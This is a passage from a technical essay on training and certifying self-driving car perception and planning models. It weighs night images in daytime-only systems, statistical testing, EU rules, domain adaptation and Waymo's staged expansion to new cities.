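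*Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020), a draft by engineers from French rail, aerospace and automotive companies, comes closer to demanding that night images be removed. It recommends that developers list the variables that define the ODD, including time of day and brightness, and make both training and test data traceable to it. It also recommends removing "outliers", which it defines as data irrelevant to the operation. Night images arguably fit that definition if the car never drives in the dark.

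However, the draft has looser rules for training than for testing. A test of operating performance should contain each condition in the proportion expected in use. Cappi and colleagues don't require training data to be strictly representative, and they let developers over-represent difficult or critical situations, such as an aircraft's take-off and landing. A late stop after sunset is comparable because it is rare but dangerous. A developer could therefore keep night images and still satisfy the traceability rule by recording which part of the ODD, or which fallback, each group of images serves.

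### Testing the finished model and leaving training free

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) reject rules on training data altogether. They wrote *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* as a criticism of the draft EU AI Act, and propose that certification should rest on three things:

1. A definition of the application domain precise enough that someone could draw random samples from it.
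2. Minimum performance requirements that follow from an analysis of the risks.
3. A statistical test on fresh, independent samples that nobody involved in training has seen.

For the country-road car, the domain definition might be a sampling procedure. The tester picks a permitted road segment and a minute between sunrise and sunset at random, weighted by expected use, and records the scene with the production camera. The performance requirement might be that the detector misses at most 0.5% of pedestrians within 50 metres.

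Cappi and colleagues give a formula that shows what such a test can establish. With 1 − δ confidence,

true error rate ≤ p + √(2p × ln(1/δ) / n) + 2 × ln(1/δ) / n

where p is the error rate in the test and n is the number of independent samples. If the detector misses 20 of 10,000 pedestrians, p is 0.2%. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the true rate is then at most 0.37%, so the detector passes.

Nessler and colleagues call direct restrictions on the training set "at best futile and at worst counterproductive", because nobody can predict from a set of images what a network with millions of weights will do after learning from them. They argue that making the set representative doesn't help much, since some images affect the result more than others and what the network learns depends largely on complicated correlations between examples. Developers can only find out how the finished model behaves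 by testing it, so they should be free to add whatever improves the result, including artificial images and images from outside the application domain.

This argument is convincing for measured performance. If the detector misses 0.2% of pedestrians in a proper random test, that figure holds even if the developer trained it on night images. Doms works for TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company with a commercial interest in mandatory tests, but the statistical reasoning doesn't depend on that.

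The approach is less proven for dangerous machines. Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021) describe an earlier certification scheme from the same group in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*. The scheme covers only low-risk applications, and they consider certification of robots that share a workspace with people to be some time away. Nessler and colleagues themselves describe domain shift as an unsolved problem for certification.

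### When the description of the domain is wrong

A random test is reliable only for the conditions from which the tester draws the samples. Suppose a detector is approved for daytime use, but the team records its test images between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. In summer, those images will contain no low sun. The detector may pass the test and then fail in low sun at 7 p.m., well within its permitted hours.

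Random sampling can pick up conditions that nobody thought to list. If the tester samples from all daytime driving, tunnels will appear in the right proportion even if the definition never mentions them. But that proportion may be tiny. Suppose one pedestrian encounter in 2,000 happens in a tunnel. A sample of 10,000 encounters then contains about five of these. If the detector misses all five, on top of 20 misses elsewhere, the upper limit on its miss rate rises only from 0.37% to 0.43%, and it still passes.

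Nessler and colleagues allow testers to sample critical conditions more heavily and correct for this in the calculation. This would expose the failure only if testers thought to include tunnels among those conditions.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines "novelty" data as data that lies inside the domain as described, but would have been outside it if the description had included a missing parameter. For example, a tunnel at noon satisfies "sun above the horizon", but would have been excluded if the developer had also listed a minimum light level.

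A related mistake is to choose the right parameter but give it the wrong value. In the paper's main example, the designers specify a take-off system for speeds up to Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that. If the system was meant to serve those aircraft too, the designers would discover the omission only in operation.

A wrong description of the domain also causes problems when developers match the training data to it, probably worse ones than when they choose the data freely. If the description omits tunnels, a developer who follows it leaves them out of both the training data and the tests. A developer who is free to choose the data might have included night images for some other reason, which might help the detector in a dark tunnel. This is plausible but unproven, since none of the experiments below tested tunnels.

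### What night images do to daytime performance

If training on night images made a detector worse by day, that would be a good reason to leave them out of a daytime system's training data. Several experiments compare detectors trained with and without night images on daytime test images, though most were run for another purpose.

In the BDD100K experiment by Yu and colleagues, every training set was the same size, so each night image in the random mix replaced another image. Hashemi and colleagues instead kept all their daytime images and added night ones. Pham, Sevestre and colleagues (2019), in *A\*3D Dataset*, did the same with recordings from Singapore, using two detectors that combine camera and lidar, F-PointNet and AVOD. About a third of their 5,208 training frames were recorded at night. *See Clearer at Night* (2019) used software to turn 2,000 training images into artificial night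 scenes for a model that labels every pixel.

Each row uses that study's own measure, so scores can be compared only within a row. The figures for Pham and colleagues are for cars of moderate difficulty.

| Experiment | Day test: day-only training | Day test: mixed training | Night test: day-only training | Night test: mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 30.6 | 29.5 | 23.6 | 26.0 |
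| Hashemi and colleagues | 52.6 | 51.7 | 35.4 | 41.1 |
| Pham and colleagues, F-PointNet | 75.6 | 73.7 | 67.5 | 73.6 |
| Pham and colleagues, AVOD | 77.8 | 78.4 | 76.6 | 77.4 |
| *See Clearer at Night* | 52.1 | 53.0 | 32.7 | 43.1 |

Mixed training changed the daytime score by less than two points in every case. It lowered the score in three comparisons and raised it in two. At night it helped every time, by between 0.8 and 10.4 points, although the largest gain comes from only 32 night test images. ("Night" in the first row means all images not taken in daytime, including dawn and dusk.)

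The drop in Yu and colleagues' experiment may simply come from having fewer daytime examples. That can't explain the drops for Hashemi and colleagues' detector or F-PointNet, which kept all their daytime images. Perhaps these networks had too little capacity for both conditions, or spent less of their training on daytime scenes. The differences could also be due to chance, because the studies report one score per model, without the spread across repeated training runs.

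AVOD had a larger drop on the hardest cars by day, from 76.7 to 70.5, when Pham and colleagues added night frames to the training data. On the hardest cars at night it rose from 69.8 to 76.9, and on all the test frames together it rose slightly. Changes of this size probably reflect the scoring method. The paper follows the KITTI protocol, which at the time measured precision at only 11 levels of recall, so a detector that reaches one more level can gain up to 9 points.

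The Singapore data is also imperfect evidence about daytime driving. Recording generally began in the afternoon and ended before midnight, so the "day" frames contain little or no morning light.

Wildlife cameras offer an analogy. Hashemi and colleagues also trained a network to tell whether a picture from one contained an animal. Adding night pictures to the training data lowered the network's daytime F1, a score that combines missed animals with false alarms, from 71.1 to 69.4 and raised its night score from 7.3 to 44.5. In *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection*, Moallem, Pathirage and colleagues (2020) found a clearer advantage in handling day and night images separately. Two networks, one for day and one for night, reached 96% accuracy overall, compared with 91% for a single network trained on both.

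These cameras switch to infrared after dark, so their night pictures differ from daytime ones far more than a car camera's do. Moallem and colleagues also cropped only the daytime pictures, and they don't report the single network's errors separately for day and night. Their result supports using two networks for two kinds of image, but it doesn't show that night pictures made the single network worse by day.

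### Reasons to leave night images out

Labelling is expensive, so a developer with a fixed budget who labels night images can label fewer daytime ones. If the car will rarely drive in the dark, the money may be better spent on more examples of low sun or hidden pedestrians.

Night images are also harder to label correctly. If annotators miss people in dark clothes, training counts the detector's correct guesses as errors, and it learns to treat dim upright shapes as background. It could then miss people in a shaded lane at noon. Label quality can matter a great deal. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which a model made 30% fewer errors after specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of majority vote. Converting labelled daytime images into night scenes avoids part of the problem because the labels still apply, but the artificial images are less useful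 than real ones. In *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, modifying the training images raised a day-trained detector's night score from 31.8 to 37.9, while real night images raised it to as much as 45.5.

The capacity argument is that one network may struggle to learn two very different appearances of the same object. After dark, a distant car may be visible only as a pair of headlights. *An Optimized YOLOv5 Based Approach For Real-time Vehicle Detection At Road Intersections* (2025), which used fixed cameras above junctions, reports this difficulty, but its evidence is night results. *IMMVP* (2019) offers a workaround. It trained the network with separate labels for daytime and night versions of vehicles, pedestrians and riders, so the network no longer had to find features common to both. It then merged each pair of labels when counting correct detections. A larger network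 might also solve the problem, but it would need more computing in the car.

Day-only training also lets a developer make a simple safety claim: "We trained and tested this system for daylight, and it drives only in daylight." An inspector can check this more easily than a long explanation of why the training data includes night images. But the useful part of the claim is the testing, and a developer can make the same claim about test results for a model that also learned from night images.

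Even a simple rule against night images depends on correct time labels. Hashemi and colleagues used a general model that matches images with text to sort BDD100K images labeled as daytime, and most of those it flagged as night had been taken at night. A developer who promises a training set without night images would need a similar check.

### Reasons to include them

A car limited to daytime use may still have to drive in the dark, in a tunnel or when a delay keeps it out after sunset. If the nearest safe stopping place is 2 km away, the car needs almost two minutes to reach it at 40 mph. During that time it relies on a detector that has never learned from night images, and camera detectors trained on daytime images lose much of their accuracy in the dark.

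Whether a daytime system benefits from night images depends on how often it drives in the dark. Suppose, as a rough guide, that a point of detection score matters equally by day and by night. In the experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, adding night images lowered the score by 0.9 points by day and raised it by 5.7 at night, so they would help overall only if more than about 14% of the car's encounters happened in the dark. With the figures from Yu and colleagues, the break-even share is about 31%. A daytime car should stay well below either figure, which favours leaving the night images out.

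But average precision is a poor measure of danger, and a point of it may matter more at night, when a pedestrian is also less likely to notice the danger in time. The break-even share also assumes as many night images as these experiments used. A smaller number might bring most of the benefit. In *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, the gains shrank as the share of night images grew, and the models trained on the two sets with the most night images scored 44.1 and 45.5 at night. The available results don't show how much a small share would reduce daytime performance.

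A developer can also avoid the trade-off by giving the car a second detector for the dark. The main detector learns only from daytime images. When the light sensor's reading falls below a set level, the car switches to the other detector, slows down and heads for a stopping place. This needs more memory and more testing, including tests of the switch itself, but it prepares the car for the dark without training the main detector on night images.

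Whether the run-time monitor should learn from night images is a separate question, and the answer depends on how the monitor works. In the scheme by Kaakai and colleagues, engineers withhold out-of-domain data from the main model but use it in the surrounding system, for example to detect anomalies. A monitor that learns to sort images into "day" and "night" needs examples of both. The monitor by Sämann and Gross instead flags images that it can't redraw well. If its developer trained it on night images, it would learn to redraw them and might stop flagging them. The developer of such a monitor needs night images to test it but should never train it on them.

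This evidence gives a regulator little reason to forbid night images in training. The measured harm to daytime performance is small and inconsistent, and a test on daytime roads would reveal it. A developer may still reasonably train the main detector only on day images if its own tests show a loss and the car has another way to stop safely after dark. The case for requiring tests is much stronger. Before a daytime car goes on sale, the maker should have to show how the car performs at dusk, in any tunnel on its routes and during a late stop.

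### What European law requires

Article 10 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the datasets used to train, validate and test a high-risk AI system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the system's intended purpose. As far as that purpose requires, the datasets must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the provider intends the system to be used.

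The article is most naturally read as requiring a daytime car's data to cover daytime driving well. It does not expressly ban additional data from other conditions, so a provider could probably include night images if it kept daytime scenes well represented and could explain why it added the others. It is harder to say what "sufficiently representative" means. Nessler and colleagues objected to this phrase in the 2023 draft, arguing that it has no meaning for a test set unless the samples are drawn at random from a well-defined distribution after training has ended.

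Article 10 does not apply directly to cars that need type approval, the process by which an authority certifies a vehicle model before sale. The Act exempts products covered by the EU's main vehicle-approval and vehicle-safety regulations from most of its duties. Instead, it amends those regulations so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data, into account when it adopts certain further rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Only vehicle legislation can therefore impose a duty on carmakers to match training data to the intended setting, and the Commission has some freedom in how to write that duty.

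California's requirement of 50,000 test miles throughout the intended domain concerns the finished system's driving rather than its training data. This is closer to what Nessler and colleagues propose, although test miles on routes the maker chooses are not a random sample.

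## Extending a system from country roads to the city

To lift a "country roads only" limit, the developer collects data in the city, adapts the model to that data, tests the adapted model there, and releases it in stages.

### Collecting city data

How much data a developer needs depends on what has changed. A lidar detector trained in Germany lost accuracy on larger American cars, and ten labelled American scenes restored most of it because only the detector's length estimates needed correcting. A system trained on country roads that has no class for traffic lights or trams needs many labelled examples of each, and its planner needs recordings of people responding to them.

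The developer should make separate recordings of the city for training and testing. Drivers collecting training data can seek out crossings, bus stops and streets full of parked vans. For the test recordings, they should drive on routes and at times drawn at random from the intended service, as Nessler and colleagues propose. The developer should keep these recordings from the training team.

### Fine-tuning and forgetting

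Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of new examples. The model can already hold a lane and follow a car, so it needs fewer city examples than an untrained one would. But if those examples all come from the city, training no longer penalizes errors on country roads and may overwrite weights that mattered there, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

*LoRD* (Diehl, Karkus and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in closed-loop simulation. The planner was trained on 155,366 samples from Boston and Pittsburgh, then fine-tuned on 32,901 from Singapore. The original and fine-tuned versions each drove 80 new scenarios from Boston and Pittsburgh and 80 from Singapore, and were scored from 0 to 1. The Boston and Pittsburgh scores below are calculated from the paper's averages.

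| Version of the planner | Path error, Singapore recordings | Driving score, Singapore | Driving score, old cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 3.32 m | 0.740 | 0.776 |
| Fine-tuned on Singapore | 2.53 m | 0.667 | 0.555 |
| LoRD, Singapore and old data mixed | 2.37 m | 0.708 | 0.718 |
| LoRD, Singapore data, extra training measures | 2.54 m | 0.759 | 0.697 |

Plain fine-tuning brought the planned paths closer to human drivers' paths in Singapore, but the model drove worse there, and much worse in the old cities. A developer who checked only the path error would have released the model.

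Diehl and colleagues suspect that the cause is the Singapore data, which contains fewer vehicles and lower speeds. On a nearly empty road, a car's past movement predicts its next movement well, so a model can learn to repeat that movement and ignore other traffic. In one scenario, the fine-tuned model ran into a slow car ahead. A developer extending a country-road system to the city could make the same mistake by recording mostly quiet residential streets.

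LoRD adds a small correction layer to the part of the network that produces costs and paths:

new output = old output + correction

The correction starts at zero and adds only 0.09% more weights. The researchers also retrained the old weights, so the old skills could change. The extra measures in the last row were to reward progress, penalize collisions, and hide some of the car's past movement during training.

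Only that last version beat the original planner in Singapore, by 0.019 in this test and by 0.059 when the other vehicles reacted to the car. With 80 scenarios and no repeated runs reported, the smaller difference could be due to chance. The paper's headline gain of 9.93% is this version's improvement over plain fine-tuning, which did worse than the original planner.

Mixing old data into the new training data is the cheaper remedy. In the paper's highway experiments, one part old data to four parts new worked best, and it improved results on the new road too. A developer extending a country-road system to the city should therefore keep some country recordings in the training data and retest the system on country roads before updating any cars.

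An earlier approach changes the input instead. In *Explicit Domain Adaptation with Loosely Coupled Samples*, Scheel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) put a small converter network in front of a trained lane-change predictor to make data from new roads resemble the old data. They hoped engineers could inspect the conversion, and asked whether safety guarantees could then carry over to a new domain. Such guarantees generally can't carry over without new tests, because a guarantee for the old model helps only if the conversion is correct, and no conversion can turn a tram into something from the country-road training data.

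### Varying the simulated conditions

A developer can also prepare a model for streets without having recordings of them. *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes domain randomisation, in which the developer randomly changes inputs such as simulator images during training so that the model can't rely on details of one setting. In the experiment by Khanzada and Kwon, random changes to the images helped in unfamiliar towns but did not prevent most failures in one of them.

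The developer would have to vary the number of pedestrians, the parked cars and the junction layouts as well as the brightness, because changing the brightness of a country lane doesn't add city features such as bus lanes. Training would still cover only the variations that someone thought to program.

### Adapting with few labels or none

Labels are often the slowest part of the work. Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, present a method that can adapt an end-to-end planner using only unlabelled images from the new city. RoCA stores 7,168 learned scene summaries, each paired with a path that a human drove. For a new scene, a statistical method called a Gaussian process compares the scene with the stored ones and blends their paths:

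predicted path = average path of the closest group + similarity weights × differences from that average

The Gaussian process also estimates how uncertain its prediction is. Without recorded human paths from the new city, the developer trains the planner to match the blended paths.

Two planners were trained on public nuScenes recordings from Boston and tested on recordings from Singapore. Each cell gives the average path error over three seconds and the share of plans that would have led to a collision.

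| Method, Boston to Singapore | VAD-T planner | SparseDrive-S planner |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1.245 m, 0.430% | 0.904 m, 0.174% |
| Fine-tuned on Singapore paths | 1.193 m, 0.263% | 0.544 m, 0.114% |
| RoCA used in Boston training only | 1.178 m, 0.211% | 0.791 m, 0.154% |
| RoCA, unlabelled Singapore images | 1.025 m, 0.192% | 0.711 m, 0.132% |
| RoCA, Singapore paths | 0.946 m, 0.178% | 0.492 m, 0.096% |

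RoCA with Singapore paths performed best for both planners. Adapting without those paths also helped, but it helped SparseDrive-S much less than ordinary fine-tuning on real paths did.

RoCA can also select which recordings to use. Adapting SparseDrive-S with the 15% of Singapore samples for which the Gaussian process's predictions were most uncertain gave a collision rate of 0.102%, compared with 0.114% for ordinary fine-tuning on all the samples. This could save a developer a lot of processing, but someone still has to drive around the city to collect the recordings to select from.

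These collision rates rest on very few cases. The validation set has about 6,000 samples across both cities, so 0.1% is at most six samples. All the tests were also open-loop, and LoRD shows how badly open-loop results can mislead. The stored paths come from the source domain, which is a further problem when a system moves from country to city. If none of them shows a car waiting at a crossing, blending them won't produce a path that does.

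Yasarla and colleagues also tried artificially darkened images. Fine-tuning SparseDrive-S on them reduced its path error from 0.577 to 0.547 metres but raised its collision rate from 0.145% to 0.228%. RoCA without labels lowered the collision rate to 0.098%. This is weak evidence about night driving, because the darkening can't have made the task much harder. The unadapted planner's path error was lower on the darkened images than the 0.65 metres reported for the originals.

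### Practising on the new city's map

A self-driving system can train in a simulated copy of a city before anyone records human driving there. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, called NOMAD. The researchers first trained a model to imitate drivers in 3,200 nine-second scenarios from Boston. They then built a simulator from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and approximate traffic density, and filled it with cars driven by copies of the model.

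Each car earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. A further penalty, which grew as the car's behaviour moved away from the Boston model's, kept the driving reasonably human. The practice took 72 hours of computing on one type of graphics processor. The researchers then tested the cars in 800 Singapore scenarios and scored their realism by comparing their movements with recordings of human driving.

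| Model tested in Singapore | Reached the goal | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Boston imitation only | 42% | 0.680 |
| Imitation of 3,200 Singapore scenarios | 55% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD, best versions | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded human paths, replayed | 88% | 0.806 |

Most of the gain came from staying on the road. Failures in which the car left the road fell from 36.0% of attempts to 0.9%, and failures with a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Practising the same way in Boston before moving to Singapore helped much less, so the local map mattered. Adding recordings of human driving in Singapore to the practice improved results only modestly further.

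The result is impressive for a method that needs no local driving, but a collision in 0.7% of nine-second attempts is about one every 21 minutes of driving. Wang and colleagues say they do not claim the models are ready for deployment. The simulator also skips perception by giving each car the positions of nearby vehicles and the road layout. A country-trained system could learn the geometry of city junctions this way, but not how to detect or give way to a pedestrian.

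### How Waymo enters a new city

Waymo's expansion shows how an experienced operator handles the last two steps. In Phoenix, the company took three years to go from its early riders in 2017 to driverless public rides in 2020, according to Waymo (2022). In San Diego, it went from its first drives to a service open to everyone in less than a year.

Each Waymo deployment starts with mapping, and driving in San Diego began in November 2025, according to *Waymo is bringing its robotaxis to Las Vegas, San Diego, and Detroit* (Wessling, 2025). *Waymo is starting robotaxi service in San Diego* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes tests with a safety driver, to be followed by driverless rides for employees and then for the public. Waymo announced the employee stage on 8 July in *From the road* (2026). It received final approval in August (Aere, 2026, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*)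 and began admitting riders from its waiting list in September. It opened the service to anyone with the app on 14 October, as announced in another post titled *From the road* (2026).

| Step | San Diego | Published pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping and first drives | November 2025 | None |
| Driving with a safety driver | Early 2026 | California: 50,000 test miles |
| Driverless rides for employees | Announced July 2026 | California: another 50,000 test miles |
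| First public riders | September 2026 | California: a safety case and no "unreasonable risk" |
| Open to everyone | October 2026 | None |

The California entries come from the state's new rules for companies seeking a permit. Waymo already carried passengers in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so the state may not have required the full distance in San Diego.

Only the mileage criteria are numerical, and they measure testing effort more than safety. Even 100,000 crash-free miles would be far too few to show that a system is as safe as a human driver. The final criterion depends on judgement. Covington notes that the safety case must address at least 14 areas and that the rules leave "unreasonable risk" undefined.

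Under the California DMV rules, a company that holds a deployment permit applies to amend its operating parameters on the same form as for a new permit. Covington counts seven kinds of change that require a modification, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation. These changes trigger further requirements on mileage and the safety case. Extending a permit from country roads to city streets would presumably trigger them too.

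Waymo's own account doesn't specify what test result would delay a launch in a new city. In *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company says it compares performance in each new city with "a proven baseline", adjusts the software for local differences, and checks the result on the road and in simulation. It doesn't state the baseline or how far below it performance in a new city may fall. Its announcement of the September launches, *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), mentions months of validation on local streets and cites 94% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but gives no separate results for the three cities.

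Opening service in stages limits how many people a hidden fault can reach. In Denver, employees rode in dozens of cars for more than a month before the public could, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Driverless service there initially covered areas including RiNo, Baker and Cherry Creek, according to the Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities*. In San Antonio, Waymo began with invited riders and a limited area in February 2026, as KSAT (2026) reports, and opened to everyone only in October. In April, before that public opening, an empty car drove into floodwater.

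### What evidence should be enough

The developer should report city results separately for each condition in which it wants to drive, with the distance covered in each. For example, Waymo's driverless cars started in Denver in summer, so their record there included no driving in snow by the September opening. This gap doesn't justify keeping them off dry streets, but permission to drive in snow should wait for results from driving in snow. A country-road developer could first ask for permission to drive on dry city streets by day, and ask later for night driving and the busiest streets.

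Some conditions occur only once a year. During Fourth of July celebrations in San Francisco, where Waymo had years of experience, several of its cars got stuck in traffic until their batteries ran out, according to the Hindustan Times. A developer can't wait for enough public holidays to measure a failure rate, so it should either rehearse such events or suspend the service on those days.

The tests also have to use samples that weren't used to choose the model. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions on the same 2,000 pedestrian encounters, and every version has a true miss rate of 0.5%. Each would average 10 misses, but the luckiest would probably have about 5. The developer would pick that version and report a miss rate of 0.25%, half the true rate. Testing that version on a new sample would expose the error. Wang and colleagues ran a separate check for this kind of selection bias in NOMAD.

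The application should state a limit on the crash rate, such as 1 per million city km, and the confidence behind it. By the rule of three, that takes 3 million crash-free kilometres, which a developer can't drive in the city without first taking some risk there. It can keep the risk small by tying the size of each stage to the evidence so far. After N crash-free kilometres, the upper limit on the rate is 3/N. If the public will accept at most one expected crash in the next stage, then

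distance of next stage = 1 ÷ (3/N) = N/3

So each stage can add a third to the total. A developer that starts from 150,000 km would need 11 such stages to reach 3 million. With 100 cars each driving 200 km a day, the driving would take less than five months. If the first 150,000 km had a safety driver, the developer must count every crash the driver prevented as a crash. A major software change also restarts the count, at least in part. This is a problem for methods such as RoCA that can keep adapting the model as it drives, because the model on the road would no longer be the one that passed the test.

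Before each stage, the developer should also commit to the result that would end it. At the promised rate of 1 crash per million km, two or more crashes in 300,000 km would happen less than 4% of the time, so two crashes would be a reasonable trigger for restricting the system to country roads again while engineers investigate. A single serious crash caused by the software should have the same effect, even if it is consistent with the promised rate. The developer needs to keep the previous software ready, since the adapted version may also have become worse on country roads. If the developer delays, a regulator can enforce the withdrawal, as California can by restricting a fleet or revoking its permit.

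### How many of the miles must be local

Some developers argue that simulation and broad training can replace much of the driving in each new city. NOMAD supports this view, since practice on a map provided most of the improvement that recordings of local human driving would have added. Waymo says that the local differences it must adjust for are "becoming fewer with every city". One of its managers told Fast Company (2025) that highways look much more alike across states than surface streets, which have more nuances.

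The opposing view is that every city has features its simulator omits. Wang and colleagues list kerbside parking, unmapped access areas and local driving customs among the things their maps capture poorly. Wayve promotes broad training, but they interpret its experience as showing that a large model can enter a city without local data only if the traffic there resembles its training data. Where traffic is distinctly different, the model still needs local examples. This would apply to a system trained only on country roads in any city.

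The case for simulation is much stronger for training than for testing. A test on real streets can reveal errors a model learned in simulation, but a simulated test can have the same omission that caused them. The developer therefore has to show that its simulator predicts real driving, for example by forecasting how often the car will brake hard or get stuck in a new city and comparing the forecast with the results. The California DMV now collects data on hard braking and immobilised vehicles, which would make such forecasts easier to check.

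California's rule for heavy trucks is a compromise between the two views. According to Covington, a company must complete 1,000,000 test miles before driverless commercial service, including 200,000 in California. The one-in-five share looks arbitrary, and a mile on a desert highway in California is weak evidence of how a truck will perform in Los Angeles. A better rule would reduce the required local share as a company's forecasts for successive cities prove accurate. A developer entering its first city from country roads has no such record, so nearly all its test miles should come from that city.
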